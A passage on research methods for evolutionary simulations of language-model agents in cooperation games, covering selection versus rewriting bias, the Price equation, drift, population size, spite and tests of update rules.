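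Now suppose that selection works against generosity, so that the agents that become parents always give 4 percentage points less than the population average. Average giving settles at 44%, because the parents give 40% and rewriting brings their offspring back to 44%. A graph of average giving would show stable cooperation, even though selection favored less generous agents in every generation.

### Writing a new strategy after reading several survivors

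In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, each newcomer modifies the advice of all six survivors, so it has six parents whose traits can blend. If the survivors open with gifts of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and every newcomer takes the average, all six newcomers open with 55%. An unusually successful strategy only shifts the average instead of spreading intact. Any differences among the newcomers come from the model's random sampling.

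Blending also makes it hard to tell what a newcomer inherited from each parent. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, cites Godfrey-Smith's remark that an individual with too many parents has no parents at all. In the donor game, the model might give most weight to the highest scorer's strategy because the prompt includes the scores. That would be a further round of selection within the prompt, which the program neither controls nor records.

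The prompt also instructs the model to maximise its units and to think about what would make a successful strategy before writing one. A capable model may infer from the rules alone that everyone gets richer if everyone gives, and that giving less to stingy recipients discourages free riding. It can also learn from six earlier attempts and their scores, and may write a better strategy than any of them. Cooperation could therefore rise from generation to generation even if the program removed agents at random.

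Nettle associates this kind of change with Lamarck rather than Darwin, because the trait improves when individuals change it in response to a need, not because some leave more descendants. Gupta and colleagues make a related distinction in their fishing game between programmed agents, which vary through small mutations, and language-model agents, which vary through the rules they propose. The outcome for language-model agents therefore depends partly on the model's biases and the design of the prompt.

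### What the agents are told

Agents also read in the donor-game instructions that the best-performing half will survive. Every generation reads this same sentence, including the first, which has no parents. Agents therefore do not inherit it, and it cannot by itself explain why one generation gives more than the last.

Other parts of the prompt do change. Each donation prompt states the generation number, so a model might play the same strategy differently in generation 9 than in generation 2. The agents' names also seem to show which generation each agent came from. In a published example from generation 3, the donor is called 2_4 and the recipient 1_3. A donor that understood the numbering would know that this recipient had already survived two rounds of selection, and might treat it better or worse as a result.

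Random names and a prompt without the generation number would remove both clues. Pilgrim and colleagues go further and hide the payment rule from both the agents and the model that rewrites the prompts, so neither can adapt to it by reasoning.

### Splitting change into selection and transmission

The Price equation, which George Price derived for evolutionary biology, separates the effect of selection from everything else that changes between generations. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in a form equivalent to

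Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here *z* is the trait of interest, such as the share of its holdings that an agent gives away, and Δz̄ is the change in average *z* from one generation to the next. Fitness *w* is an agent's contribution to the next generation, scaled so that the average is 1. Δz is the difference in *z* between an agent's offspring and the agent, and E is the average over all parents.

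The selection term, Cov(w, z), is positive if agents with more of the trait contribute more to the next generation. The transmission term, E(w Δz), is positive if offspring have more of the trait than their parents.

The equation follows from the definitions. The new generation's average is E(w(z + Δz)), so the change in the average is E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Because E(w) = 1, the first two terms equal E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the covariance of w and z. Gardner stresses that the equation only separates a change into parts after it has happened and does not predict it.

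In genetics, the transmission term is usually close to zero because DNA copying is accurate and mutations don't tend to go in a useful direction. Nettle argues that the term is rarely close to zero for culture, since people change what they learn in consistent ways. The same is likely true of language models.

To apply the equation to the donor game, we have to count survivors as part of their own contribution to the next generation, as *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* does. If the six survivors share equally in the six newcomers, each survivor has a fitness of 2 and each removed agent a fitness of 0. Let *S* and *R* be the average giving of the survivors and the removed agents before the changeover. Let *S′* be what the survivors give in the next generation and *N* what the newcomers give. The change in average giving is then

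(S − R)/2 + (S′ − S) + (N − S′)/2

The term (S − R)/2 is selection, and the rest is transmission. The term S′ − S measures how much the survivors change their giving when they play the same strategies with new partners. The term (N − S′)/2 is half of how much more the newcomers give than the survivors they play alongside.

The table shows three invented populations in which average giving rises from 50% to 54%:

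| Survivors gave | Removed agents gave | Survivors give next | Newcomers give | Selection | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 46% | 54% | 54% | +4 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 58% | 0 | +4 |
| 47% | 53% | 47% | 61% | −3 | +7 |

Nettle simulated similar cases with 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each learning from five singers in the previous generation. In one case, learners preferred singers with predictable songs. In another, they chose singers at random but tended to simplify what they heard. In the third, they preferred singers with unpredictable songs but simplified the songs even more. Songs became more predictable in all three cases, and the graphs of the averages looked almost identical.

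The selection term also includes chance. If a generous agent survives because it happened to receive a large last gift, the covariance goes up even though generosity played no part. Gardner notes that replacing each agent's actual fitness with its expected fitness removes this effect. With 12 agents, estimating expected fitness would require running the game many times with the same strategies.

### What drove the rise in the donor game

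Vallinder and Hughes chart how much each agent gave in each generation of each model's best run. Average giving rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. These seem to be relative changes, not percentage points. Giving in Claude's successful runs started at 50% to 54%, and nine relative increases of 4.35% would bring it to between 73% and 79%, which fits final resources of up to about 6,000 units. Nine increases of 4.35 percentage points would bring it to about 90%, and agents would then average around 13,000 units.

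The selection term was positive when survivors had given more than the removed agents, which happened at six of the nine changeovers in the Claude run and two of the nine in the GPT-4o run. By chance alone, six or more would occur about 25% of the time, and two or fewer about 9%. So the evidence that selection worked against givers in the GPT-4o run is slightly stronger than the evidence that it favoured them in the Claude run, though neither is strong.

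For selection alone to raise giving by 4.35% per generation, survivors would have to give more than removed agents by 8.7% of average giving. In a population that averages 50%, survivors would have to give about 52.2% and removed agents 47.8%. Survivors gave no more than removed agents at three of the nine changeovers, so the gap at the other six would have to average at least 13%. Vallinder and Hughes saw only a weak effect, so selection probably did not cause the whole increase.

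New strategies could produce the same rise if newcomers gave 8.7% more than the survivors they played alongside, for example 54.4% instead of 50%. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the previous generation's survivors, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. They call this evidence anecdotal but consistent with a mutation bias towards generosity in Claude and against it in GPT-4o.

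Comparing newcomers with the previous generation can be misleading because the survivors may also give more once they have more generous partners. If survivors gave 50% in the last generation and now give 53%, newcomers that also give 53% would look 3 percentage points more generous than the survivors when compared with the last generation.

To deal with this, Vallinder and Hughes proposed comparing the strategies of new agents against a fixed background population. For instance, each newcomer and each survivor could play separately with the same 11 partners, whose strategies never change. If the newcomers still gave more, the model must have written more generous strategies than the ones it read. They left this test for future work, but the existing data would allow a rougher check by comparing newcomers and survivors within the same generation, when both have nearly the same partners.

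Opening gifts also help show whether the strategies themselves changed, because a donor in the first round has no record to respond to. In three published pairs of Claude strategies, the opening gift was 40% in all three first-generation strategies and 62%, 55% and 60% in the tenth-generation ones. If these examples are typical, the strategies became more generous, and the rise in giving was not just a response to kinder partners. Selection may have helped higher openings survive, but it could not have created them, so if no first-generation strategy opened above 50%, for example, the model must have written the higher openings later.

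If the test confirmed a mutation bias, cooperation would still have risen, but mainly because of how Claude 3.5 Sonnet revises advice rather than because generous agents outcompete stingy ones.

### Arithmetic markets with a neutral control

In an experiment released in October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues used a neutral control to measure what rewriting does without selection. The experiment concerns arithmetic, and its agents don't play a game with each other, so the results cannot show whether selection favours giving.

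Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, which began as rewordings of the same two sentences. In each round, every agent got the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. There were ten runs under each of three conditions:

- In the *accuracy market*, agents earned 100 units for any answer but paid a fine of 500 if it was wrong. Tokens cost nothing.
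- In the *token market*, agents earned 100 units for any answer and paid 1 unit for every token they produced. Wrong answers cost nothing.
- In the *neutral control*, there were no payments. The program removed two random agents each round and chose their replacements' parents at random.

Agents in the two markets started with 1,000 units and left when their balance fell below zero. The program then picked a parent at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the parent's prompt for the new agent. An agent in the accuracy market broke even if it was right 80% of the time, and went bankrupt if its first three answers were wrong. An agent in the token market broke even at 100 tokens per answer.

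| | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

All the changes in the two markets were statistically significant, but neither change in the neutral control was. For the control's rise in accuracy, *p* was 0.039 before correction for the paper's 12 tests and 0.117 after it. The rise was 29 points, which is still too large to ignore just because it was not significant in ten runs. Pilgrim and colleagues likewise say they cannot rule out some mutation bias towards more elaborate working.

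The neutral runs remove and copy agents at random, which makes the expected selection term of the Price equation zero, so their 29-point rise in accuracy is an estimate of the effect of rewriting alone. Accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market. Selection probably accounts for more than the 28-point difference, because the neutral runs created 48 replacements each and the accuracy-market runs only about 19, which gave a rewriting bias less opportunity to build up in the market.

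Pilgrim and colleagues instead compared the final rounds of each market directly with those of the control. In the accuracy market, accuracy was significantly higher, but token use was not. In the token market, both were significantly lower. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four market changes to selection, but not the rise in token use in the accuracy market.

The token market is the stronger evidence for selection because accuracy fell there, whereas rewriting alone seems to raise it. Agents that used fewer tokens wrote out less of their working and made more mistakes, so selection for short answers lowered accuracy even though the market did not reward wrong answers. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. One late prompt from the token market began "You are a silent calculator". Selection was incomplete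 at round 25, since an agent using the average of 160 tokens would still lose 60 units per round.

The result does not settle the question about the donor game, which used an older model that had been told its goal when it wrote each strategy. A neutral control for that experiment would keep every prompt the same, including the description of the survivors as the best performers, but choose the survivors at random. If Claude's giving still rose as much, selection would not be necessary to explain the original result.

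### How often traits change

Theorists often simplify their models by assuming that mutations are extremely rare. In this small-mutation limit, each new type either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum* uses the limit to analyse 16 strategies, because the population then never contains more than two at a time. For two types, A and B, *Entropic Equilibria Selection of Stationary Extrema in Finite Populations* gives the share of time that the population spends as all A:

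ρ_A / (ρ_A + ρ_B)

Here ρ_A is the chance that a single A takes over a population of B, and ρ_B is the chance that a single B takes over a population of A. This formula gives the earlier estimate that populations with ChatGPT-4o's strategies would be non-aggressive about 70% of the time, since 8.0 / (8.0 + 3.4) = 0.70.

The 512-user simulation is far from this limit. At β = 1, a type with a constant advantage of 0.1 needs about 180 generations to spread through the population, and more than 460 further random changes happen in that time. Willis and colleagues note that such a population fluctuates around a mixture of types and never reaches fixation.

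Frequent mutation can also sustain cooperators that selection always works against. Suppose Selfish users always earn 0.1 more than Collective users and β = 1. If *p* is the Collective share, selection lowers it by about 0.05p(1 − p) per generation. If *u* is each user's chance of switching attitude, mutation raises the share by u(1 − 2p). The share settles where the two are equal:

| Chance of switching attitude per generation | Long-run Collective share |
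|---|---|
| 0.25% | 5% |
| 2.5% | 29% |
| 25% | 48% |

In this example, nearly half the population could be Collective even though the attitude is never advantageous. A lasting minority of cooperators is therefore not evidence that selection favours them, and a designer should calculate what share mutation alone would maintain.

When a model rewrites the trait, no single rate can replace *u*. The wording may change every time without affecting behaviour. In Suzuki and Arita's detailed run, "Values collaboration for personal gain and growth" and "Prioritizes personal success and growth at all costs" produced the same 16 choices. Another rewording might change several choices at once.

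Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, measured how much variety rewriting produces in short programs that steer an agent around a grid. In each chain, a model rewrote a program 300 times in a row without selection. They counted the different programs and the different structures, treating programs as having the same structure if they differed only in details such as whether the agent turns left or right. The traditional method, which replaces a random part of the program, produced about 270 different programs and 143 structures per chain. The median chain of model rewrites produced only about 10 structures, and many chains kept returning to the same few programs.

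The wording of the instruction strongly affected how many structures each chain produced. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite averaged 140 per chain when the instruction called for "exploratory modifications" and 1.7 when it called for "a small mutation". The number also varied between models, from one structure in a Claude Sonnet 4 chain to 225 in a chain from GPT-5 Mini with reasoning. In the comparison of models, Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and instruction only once, so the ranking of models is uncertain.

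These were programs for moving around a grid, and strategies in ordinary language may vary more. Still, a model can rewrite a trait hundreds of times and produce very little variation for selection to act on. Gurkan and colleagues suggest testing rewriting prompts without selection before using them. For a cooperation experiment, a designer could rewrite each starting strategy many times and have all the versions play the same fixed partners. The average change in giving would measure the mutation bias, and the spread would measure the variation available to selection. Both may shift as the population changes, so the designer should repeat the test with strategies from later generations.

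## Choosing the population size and the number of generations

Running a dozen agents takes little compute, but chance quickly changes the mix of strategies in a population that small. A strategy can spread to every agent, or disappear, even if it has no effect on scores. To choose a population size, a designer needs to know how fast this random drift happens and how large a strategy's advantage must be to outweigh it.

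### How quickly drift removes variety

Suppose a program keeps half of 12 agents but picks the six survivors at random. Each newcomer then exactly copies one survivor, also picked at random. Two agents share a parent if one copied the other or if both copied the same survivor. The 12 agents form 66 pairs:

- Two survivors (15 pairs) never share a parent.
- A survivor and a newcomer (36 pairs) do so with probability 1/6.
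- Two newcomers (15 pairs) do so with probability 1/6.

For a random pair, the chance is (36 + 15) / (6 × 66), or about 0.13.

Diversity here is the chance that two agents descend from different members of the first generation. It starts at 100% and loses 13% of its current value at each changeover between generations, so the nine changeovers of a 10-generation run remove 71% of it. With 120 agents, the chance that two agents share a parent is only 0.0125, and nine changeovers remove about 11%.

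The number of parents matters as much as the number of agents. If only two of the 12 agents survive, diversity halves at every changeover. If six survive, copying each exactly once, rather than choosing at random which to copy, reduces the loss of diversity over nine changeovers from 71% to 58%.

These figures assume that the program breaks ties at random, but it may not. *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma* describes small populations that quickly lost genetic diversity. It also reports that the sorting method kept tied players in their previous order, so older players tended to survive. With random ordering, the results were noisier and several patterns became fainter. If all scores are equal and incumbents win every tie, the same six agents survive forever, and cooperation looks stable only because no newcomer can stay. Shuffling the agents before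 each sort prevents this.

### What mutation and several parents change

*Fitness Uniform Optimization* notes that a population without enough mutation eventually converges on one genome, even when there is no selection. Mutation replaces some of the variety that drift removes. If each newcomer in the random top-half design has a 10% chance of carrying an entirely new trait, diversity settles at about 46% with 12 agents and 90% with 120.

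In the donor game, newcomers draw on the advice of all six survivors, and their texts are nearly always new. Behaviour can still converge, much faster than under copying, but counting different texts would not detect this effect of drift. If survival is random and every newcomer opens with the average of the survivors' opening gifts, the variance of opening gifts falls by 55% at each changeover, and by 91% over three.

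After that, the only variety left is what the model adds when it writes. Suppose its writing scatters opening gifts around the inherited value with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The spread across the population then settles at these levels:

| What a newcomer inherits | 12 agents | 120 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One survivor's gift | 3.9 points | 12.6 points |
| The average of all survivors' gifts | 1.9 points | 2.0 points |

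Adding agents does little to increase variety when newcomers blend everything they read. To get more variety in that case, a designer has to change the prompt or show each newcomer only one survivor.

### When selection outweighs drift

The usual rule of thumb, given in *Molecular Population Genetics*, is that drift dominates when *Nₑs* is below 1 and selection dominates when it is above 1. Here *s* is the fitness advantage, the proportion by which one type contributes more to the next generation than another. *Nₑ* is the effective population size, the size at which an idealised population, whose members all have equal reproductive potential, would drift at the same rate as the actual population.

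The shift from drift to selection is gradual. If two types each start with half the population, the favoured one takes over about 73% of the time when *Nₑs* is 1, and 99% when it is 5. A designer should therefore aim for an *Nₑs* well above 1.

In the top-half design, *Nₑ* is about two thirds of the number of agents, because fewer than half of them supply all the newcomers in a typical changeover. Suppose one type survives 52.5% of the time and the other 47.5%, an advantage *s* of about 10%. With 12 agents, *Nₑs* is 0.8, and the better type takes over about two thirds of the time from an even start. With 120 agents, *Nₑs* is 8, and the better type almost always takes over.

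The Fermi rule gives a similar contrast. If all agents update together, with a payoff gap of 0.1 and β = 1, *Nₑs* is about 0.8 for 12 agents and 34 for 512.

Stricter selection is a poor substitute for more agents. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2025) models a population in which the program ranks individuals by a noisy score but offspring inherit only the underlying quality. Keeping fewer individuals sped up improvement until a critical point, then slowed it down because the highest scores increasingly belonged to the luckiest individuals. The analysis assumes very large populations, so it does not show what share of 12 agents should survive. But luck also affects rankings in the donor game, where a single late gift can decide who ranks first.

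### Founding lineages in the arithmetic markets

Pilgrim and colleagues traced the agents in their arithmetic markets back to the 20 founders of each run. The table gives averages over ten runs per condition.

| | Replaced per round | Founders with descendants at the end | Largest founder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token market | 1.99 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Accuracy market | 0.74 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Neutral control | 2 | 6.7 | 32% |

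Even without selection, two thirds of the founding lineages disappeared in 25 rounds. So if only a third of the original prompts leave descendants, that is not evidence that those prompts were better.

The token market replaced agents at almost the same rate as the control, but in eight of its ten runs every final agent descended from one founder, which never happened in the control. The accuracy market's surviving lineages were closer in number to the control's, but it replaced far fewer agents. Random replacement at that slower rate would have left about ten lineages, so selection seems to have removed about half of them.

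Luck can reduce the number of lineages even if the winners did not have better prompts. Both markets drew parents from the five most profitable agents, so an agent with a lucky start could stay in that group and have many descendants. In the token market, luck is an unlikely explanation because token use fell repeatedly. Where behaviour has not changed, a designer should be more suspicious that a dominant lineage was lucky.

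### When harming a rival pays

Small populations also change what selection favours. Schaffer (1988) showed in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* that a stable strategy in a finite population is "spiteful". It lowers competitors' payoffs as well as raising its own, and this effect is stronger in smaller populations.

The reason is that selection acts on relative standing. Suppose an agent gives up *c* units to destroy *h* units belonging to the other *N* − 1 agents. Their average falls by *h*/(*N* − 1), so the agent gains on them if

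h / (N − 1) > c

An agent must destroy more than 11 units for every unit it gives up in a population of 12, and more than 511 in a population of 512.

*Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018) measures the effect of population size in contests where players spend effort to win a prize. With *n* contestants, the stable effort is *n*/(*n* − 1) times the Nash equilibrium level, at which no player could earn more by changing only its own effort. That is 9% above the Nash level with 12 contestants and 0.2% above it with 512. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) models the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can refuse it, leaving both with nothing. Under strong selection, it likewise found less spite with 100 agents than with 10 or 20.

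Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, derive the same factor of 1/(*N* − 1), but argue that an agent that gains from reduced competition is acting selfishly, not spitefully. This disagreement is about classification and does not affect which agents spread.

In the donor game, a punisher destroys only 2 units for each unit it spends, far short of the 11 that this condition requires, so Schaffer's effect alone cannot make punishment advantageous there. Truncation can make it advantageous, as in the earlier example where the seventh-ranked agent harms the sixth, because the punisher needs to overtake only one rival to survive.

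Adding agents does not make giving advantageous either. When an agent gives 10 units and the recipient gets 20, the donor loses 10.8 units relative to the population average with 12 agents, and still loses 10.02 with 512.

Sometimes the system being modelled has a small population. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* applies the argument to firms with market power, which may give up some profit if their competitors lose more. If a simulation represents a market with five AI providers, increasing the population to 500 would remove an incentive that the real providers have.

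### When to stop

Without mutation, a run can stop at fixation, because nothing can change afterwards. Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, calculate how long fixation takes in a Moran process. If payoffs make no difference, a trait that starts with one agent and eventually takes over needs *N*(*N* − 1) steps on average, which is 132 steps for 12 agents and about 262,000 for 512. In large populations, fixation is faster than this if at least one of the two strategies can resist invasion once it is common, and much slower if they tend to coexist.

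If a simulation includes mutation, the designer has to choose when to end it, and 10 generations may be too few to see cooperation fail. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual-based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* (Hastings, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple formula for the spread of a type with a constant advantage *s*. If *p* is the type's share of the population, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] rises by *s* per generation. With an advantage of 10%, one defector among 12 agents would need about 24 generations to reach half the population, if chance does not remove it first. By the tenth generation, after nine changeovers, defectors would make up only 18% of the population. One defector among 120 agents would need about 48 generations to reach half, so a larger population also needs a longer run.

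A defector must also appear before it can spread. The donor game creates 54 new agents in a run. Suppose the model writes a free-riding strategy for one in 50 new agents, and one in five of those strategies takes hold. The chance that an invasion begins during the run is then only 19%.

The number of generations affects how to interpret Vallinder and Hughes's results. The crashes in cooperation among Gemini agents occurred within the 10 generations, but the Claude runs differed from each other most in the later ones. The three successful Claude populations may have been stable, or they may have been a few generations away from a crash.

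To decide how many generations to run before measuring, a designer can start some runs with mostly cooperative strategies and others with mostly uncooperative ones. If both sets reach the same average level of cooperation and stay there, the starting mix no longer matters and measurement can begin. If they settle at different levels, the result depends on the starting mix, and the designer should report both. The designer should also fix the end point before the main runs begin, because cooperation can swing widely, as it did in Suzuki and Arita's populations, and stopping at a high point would make almost any design look successful.

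### Cost and the number of runs

A donor-game run with Claude cost about $10 in 2024. It included 1,440 donation decisions and 66 strategies, which works out to about two thirds of a cent each. The cost grows in proportion to the number of agents, rounds and generations, so a run with 120 agents and 100 generations would have cost about $1,000 at the same price. If every agent plays every other, the cost per generation grows roughly with the square of the population.

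Even a modest increase in population size can be worthwhile. With 24 agents instead of 12, the donor game could have run for 12 rounds without any pair meeting twice, at a cost of about $20.

The number of runs should depend on how precise the answer needs to be. Three of the five Claude runs developed cooperation, which is compatible with a true success rate from 15% to 95%. Measuring a rate near 60% to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 runs, which would cost a little over $900 at the 2024 price. Adding agents to each run does not replace additional runs, because agents in the same run influence and descend from one another. Pilgrim and colleagues treat each run as a single observation for this reason.

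A few large runs can detect weak selection more efficiently than many small ones, and Hastings and colleagues recommend them for their malaria simulations. In the top-half design, for example, suppose the type with a 10% advantage again starts with half the places. After nine changeovers, its average share is about 64% with 12 agents and 71% with 120, and the standard deviation between runs is 42 and 16 percentage points, respectively. An 80% chance of detecting the advantage at the usual 5% significance level requires about 75 runs of 12 agents or five runs of 120. The large runs use a third fewer agents in total because drift removes less of the variety that selection needs.

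Starting with equal shares also helps. Hastings and colleagues introduced the advantageous type at 50% because estimates were much noisier when it started out rarer. But in a game, a strategy's advantage usually changes with the mix of strategies, so a measurement at 50% does not show whether a single defector could invade.

Writing strategies as code changes these limits almost completely. Each 2,000-generation run of Willis and colleagues' 512-user simulation needed about 82 million moves. If a language model had chosen each move at two thirds of a cent, one run would have cost more than half a million dollars. Instead, they used about two model calls to write each of the 9,216 strategies and ran the resulting code to produce the moves, even with 100 runs per condition.

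However, a coded strategy cannot respond sensibly to a situation its author did not anticipate, whereas a model that chooses each move might. The population also cannot produce a strategy outside the set written in advance, however many generations the simulation runs. One compromise is to use coded strategies to find a suitable population size and run length, then spend the budget for model calls on a few runs with those settings in which the models choose every move.

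## Testing whether the rule produced the result

Suppose a paper reports that cooperation rose over the generations and concludes that selection favoured cooperative agents. The choice of update rule, the model's rewriting, the starting mix or luck could have produced the same graph. A reviewer can check for these with six tests, starting with the one most likely to overturn the conclusion:

1. Rerun the simulation with random survival. If cooperation rises just as much, selection is not needed to explain the rise.
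2. Replay the same payoffs under another update rule. If cooperation then falls, the conclusion holds only for the original rule.
3. Vary the survival share or β. If cooperation rises by the same amount however weak selection is, something other than payoff is driving it.
4. Have early and late strategies play the same fixed partners. If both cooperate equally, the strategies did not become more cooperative, and the agents were only responding to each other.
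5. Put a few defectors into a cooperative population, and a few cooperators into a population of defectors. If the defectors spread, the cooperation was not stable. If the cooperators cannot spread, the result depended on the starting mix.
6. Report welfare as well as cooperation. If cooperation rises and welfare does not, the population gained nothing from it.

### Matching the random control

The first test needs the same prompts and the same number of replacements as the original. Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral control replaced far more agents than their accuracy market did. A closer match would copy the timing of replacements in each original run. If a run replaced three agents in round 8, its control would replace three randomly chosen agents in that round.

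A control is needed even when the level of cooperation stays flat. If cooperation stays at 50% under selection and falls to 30% with random survival, selection is offsetting a bias against cooperation in the rewriting. A study should report the difference between the two conditions, with a margin of error calculated across runs. Finding a statistically significant rise with selection and a non-significant one without it is not enough, because two similar rises can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

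### The same payoffs under three rules

The second test takes little compute when the strategies are fixed, because a table of payoffs is enough to simulate any rule. For example, with four agents of each attitude, the ChatGPT-4o Default strategies of Willis and colleagues (2025) give an aggressive agent an expected total payoff of 22.8, a cooperative agent 27.2 and a neutral agent 27.1.

With these expected scores, keeping the top half removes all four aggressive agents at once, along with two of the other eight. Aggressive agents make up 33.3% of the population, and proportional copying picks one as a parent 29.6% of the time, so 12 copies would include 3.6 aggressive agents on average.

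Copying probabilities under the Fermi rule depend on how payoffs are scaled. Each agent has 11 opponents and receives a payoff between 0 and 5 in each round, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the gap between cooperative and aggressive agents is 4.3/55, or 0.079. At β = 1, an aggressive agent then copies a cooperative one 52% of the time, and a cooperative agent copies an aggressive one 48% of the time. If all 12 agents update together, the expected number of aggressive agents falls only from 4 to 3.9. Without the rescaling, these probabilities would be 99% and 1% at the same β.

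Starting with eight aggressive agents and two of each other type, all three types expect about 21.4. Chance therefore decides the first step under every rule, but the rules differ in what they do once chance has broken the tie. The table gives the probability that the population ends up entirely aggressive:

| Update rule | From 4:4:4 | From 8:2:2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random survival | 33% | 67% |
| Keep the top half, copy each survivor once | 0% | 50% |
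| Proportional copying (Moran process) | 21% | 61% |
| Fermi rule, β = 1, payoffs from 0 to 1 | 27% | 63% |

These figures use expected scores and random tie-breaking. In the last two rows, cooperative and neutral agents count as one type, and one agent is updated at a time.

The 50% figure for the top-half rule comes from the draw that breaks the tie. If five or six of the six survivors are aggressive, aggressive agents take over. If three or fewer are aggressive, the other types outscore them in the next generation and take over. These two outcomes are equally likely, even though two thirds of the population started as aggressive.

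The conclusion that aggression is at a disadvantage from a balanced start therefore passes the second test, but the size of the disadvantage depends on the rule. With the Fermi rule, 100 runs would usually be too few to distinguish 27% from the neutral 33%. If two research groups tested identical strategies under different rules, one could report that selection eliminates aggression and the other that it has no clear effect.

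In a real run, agents draw a new strategy for each match, so some aggressive agents would score well enough to survive even under truncation. Randomly sampling the recorded match scores, instead of using averages, would account for this.

A payoff table cannot replace a full rerun if the rule affects what the agents do. The prompt in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game states the survival rule, so a designer testing another rule would have to change the prompt and rerun every generation.

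### Changing the strength of selection

The third test lowers β from its value in the original run toward zero, where cooperation should approach its level in the random control. If the effect changes direction as β falls, the conclusion has to state the range of β in which it holds. In the 512-user simulation of Willis and colleagues (2026), the poor results in large groups persisted in this test, but the Collective majority in the small-group common-pool game disappeared at β = 4.

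Under truncation, a different survival share also changes how many new agents the program creates. Each share therefore needs its own random control.

### Playing against fixed partners

Willis and colleagues (2025) compared aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents against fixed opponents. They entered the agents in a tournament with 11 standard strategies written by people, including tit-for-tat and a random player, and repeated it 200 times. The cooperative and neutral agents did well with both models and the aggressive ones did badly. After ChatGPT-4o criticised and rewrote its strategies, its aggressive agents did markedly better against the same 11 opponents, so the improvement must have come from the rewritten strategies.

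The same comparison works between generations, as in the test Vallinder and Hughes proposed for the donor game. It shows whether the strategies changed, and the random control shows whether selection caused the change.

Willis and colleagues acknowledge that aggressive strategies might do better against a different set of partners. A strategy from late in the simulation may give more to generous partners and less to stingy ones, and an average across all partners would hide both changes. The fixed group should therefore include generous, stingy and conditional partners, and the designer should report the results for each kind separately.

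### Introducing defectors and cooperators

The fifth test compares how often newcomers take over the population with the neutral benchmark, which is their starting share. With the ChatGPT-4o payoffs and the Moran process, two aggressive agents among ten non-aggressive ones take over the population 8% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Two non-aggressive agents among ten aggressive ones take over 17.5% of the time, almost exactly the chance rate. With these payoffs, selection helps preserve cooperation once it is common, but it gives cooperators almost no help in taking over an aggressive population, so the results don't support the claim that selection produces cooperation.

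Detecting the difference between 8% and 17% takes about 120 runs, unless the designer can calculate the difference from a payoff table. The newcomers should also be good at exploiting the population. For example, the designer can show a capable model the cooperative strategies and have it write a strategy that earns as much as possible against them.

Adding one or two defectors may do little visible harm even when adding more would cause a collapse, so a designer can raise the number step by step to find the point at which cooperation fails. Willis and colleagues (2026) tested every proportion of each model's Collective and Selfish strategies, in groups of 4 to 256, with 200 random draws for each mix. In the public goods game, welfare with Claude's and GPT's strategies collapsed when the Collective share fell to around 40%. Welfare with Gemini's strategies stayed good even when all of them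 were Selfish.

### When more cooperation lowers welfare

The collective-risk game, where a group succeeds if at least half its members contribute, shows why the sixth test is necessary. These are the results of one round in a group of four:

| Contributors | Total payoff | Welfare on the 0–100% scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 14% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | 100% |
| 4 | 8 | 71% |

A rise in cooperation from 50% to 100% would lower welfare from 100% to 71%, because the extra contributions bring no benefit. Willis and colleagues report that the models' Collective strategies tend to contribute too much in this game, which also makes it easier for Selfish strategies to spread, since a few players can stop contributing without putting the target at risk.

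### Which findings survive a change of rule

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, applied the second test on a much larger scale. They simulated 10,000 players who always cooperated or always defected, on grids and on random networks with the same number of neighbours. Their 1,681 payoff tables covered the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift (hawk-dove) game. They ran each table 100 times and changed the update rule while keeping everything else the same.

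The table summarises what happened on grids with six or eight neighbours per player, compared with a well-mixed population:

| Game | Copy the best neighbour | Compare with one random neighbour and copy it only if it earned more | Copy in proportion to payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | More cooperation | More cooperation | Slightly more |
| Prisoner's dilemma | More cooperation | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
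| Snowdrift | More cooperation | Less cooperation | Little effect |

The grid promoted cooperation in the stag hunt under every rule tested. In the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit that Nowak and May had found nearly disappeared unless players always copied their best neighbour. In the snowdrift game, the grid could help or harm cooperation depending on the rule. This explained why a 1996 study by Killingback and Doebeli, which used best-neighbour copying, had found that space promoted cooperation in that game, while a 2004 study by Hauert and Doebeli, which used the rule in the third column, found the opposite.

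Two other findings were robust. A grid differed from a random network mainly when a player's neighbours were also each other's neighbours, as they are on grids with six or eight neighbours per player but not four. Whether players updated all at once or one at a time rarely mattered, except in some games under best-neighbour copying and, to a lesser extent, under the proportional rule. Weaker selection under the Fermi rule reduced all the grid's effects.

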